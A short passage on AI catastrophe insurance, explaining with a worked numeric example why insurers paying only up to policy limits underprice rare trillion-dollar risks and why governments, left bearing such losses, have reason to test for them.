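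Even a well-run insurer would have little reason to estimate the largest losses correctly, because it pays only up to the policy's limit. Suppose two developers each have $1 billion of cover. The first has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, and the second has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion one. The insurer expects to pay $10 million for the first and $1 million for the second, so the first pays ten times the premium. Yet the second developer's expected harm is $1 billion, a hundred times the first's. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI disasters costing more than $50 billion. That leaves governments to bear most of those losses, which gives them the strongest reason to test for such disasters themselves.
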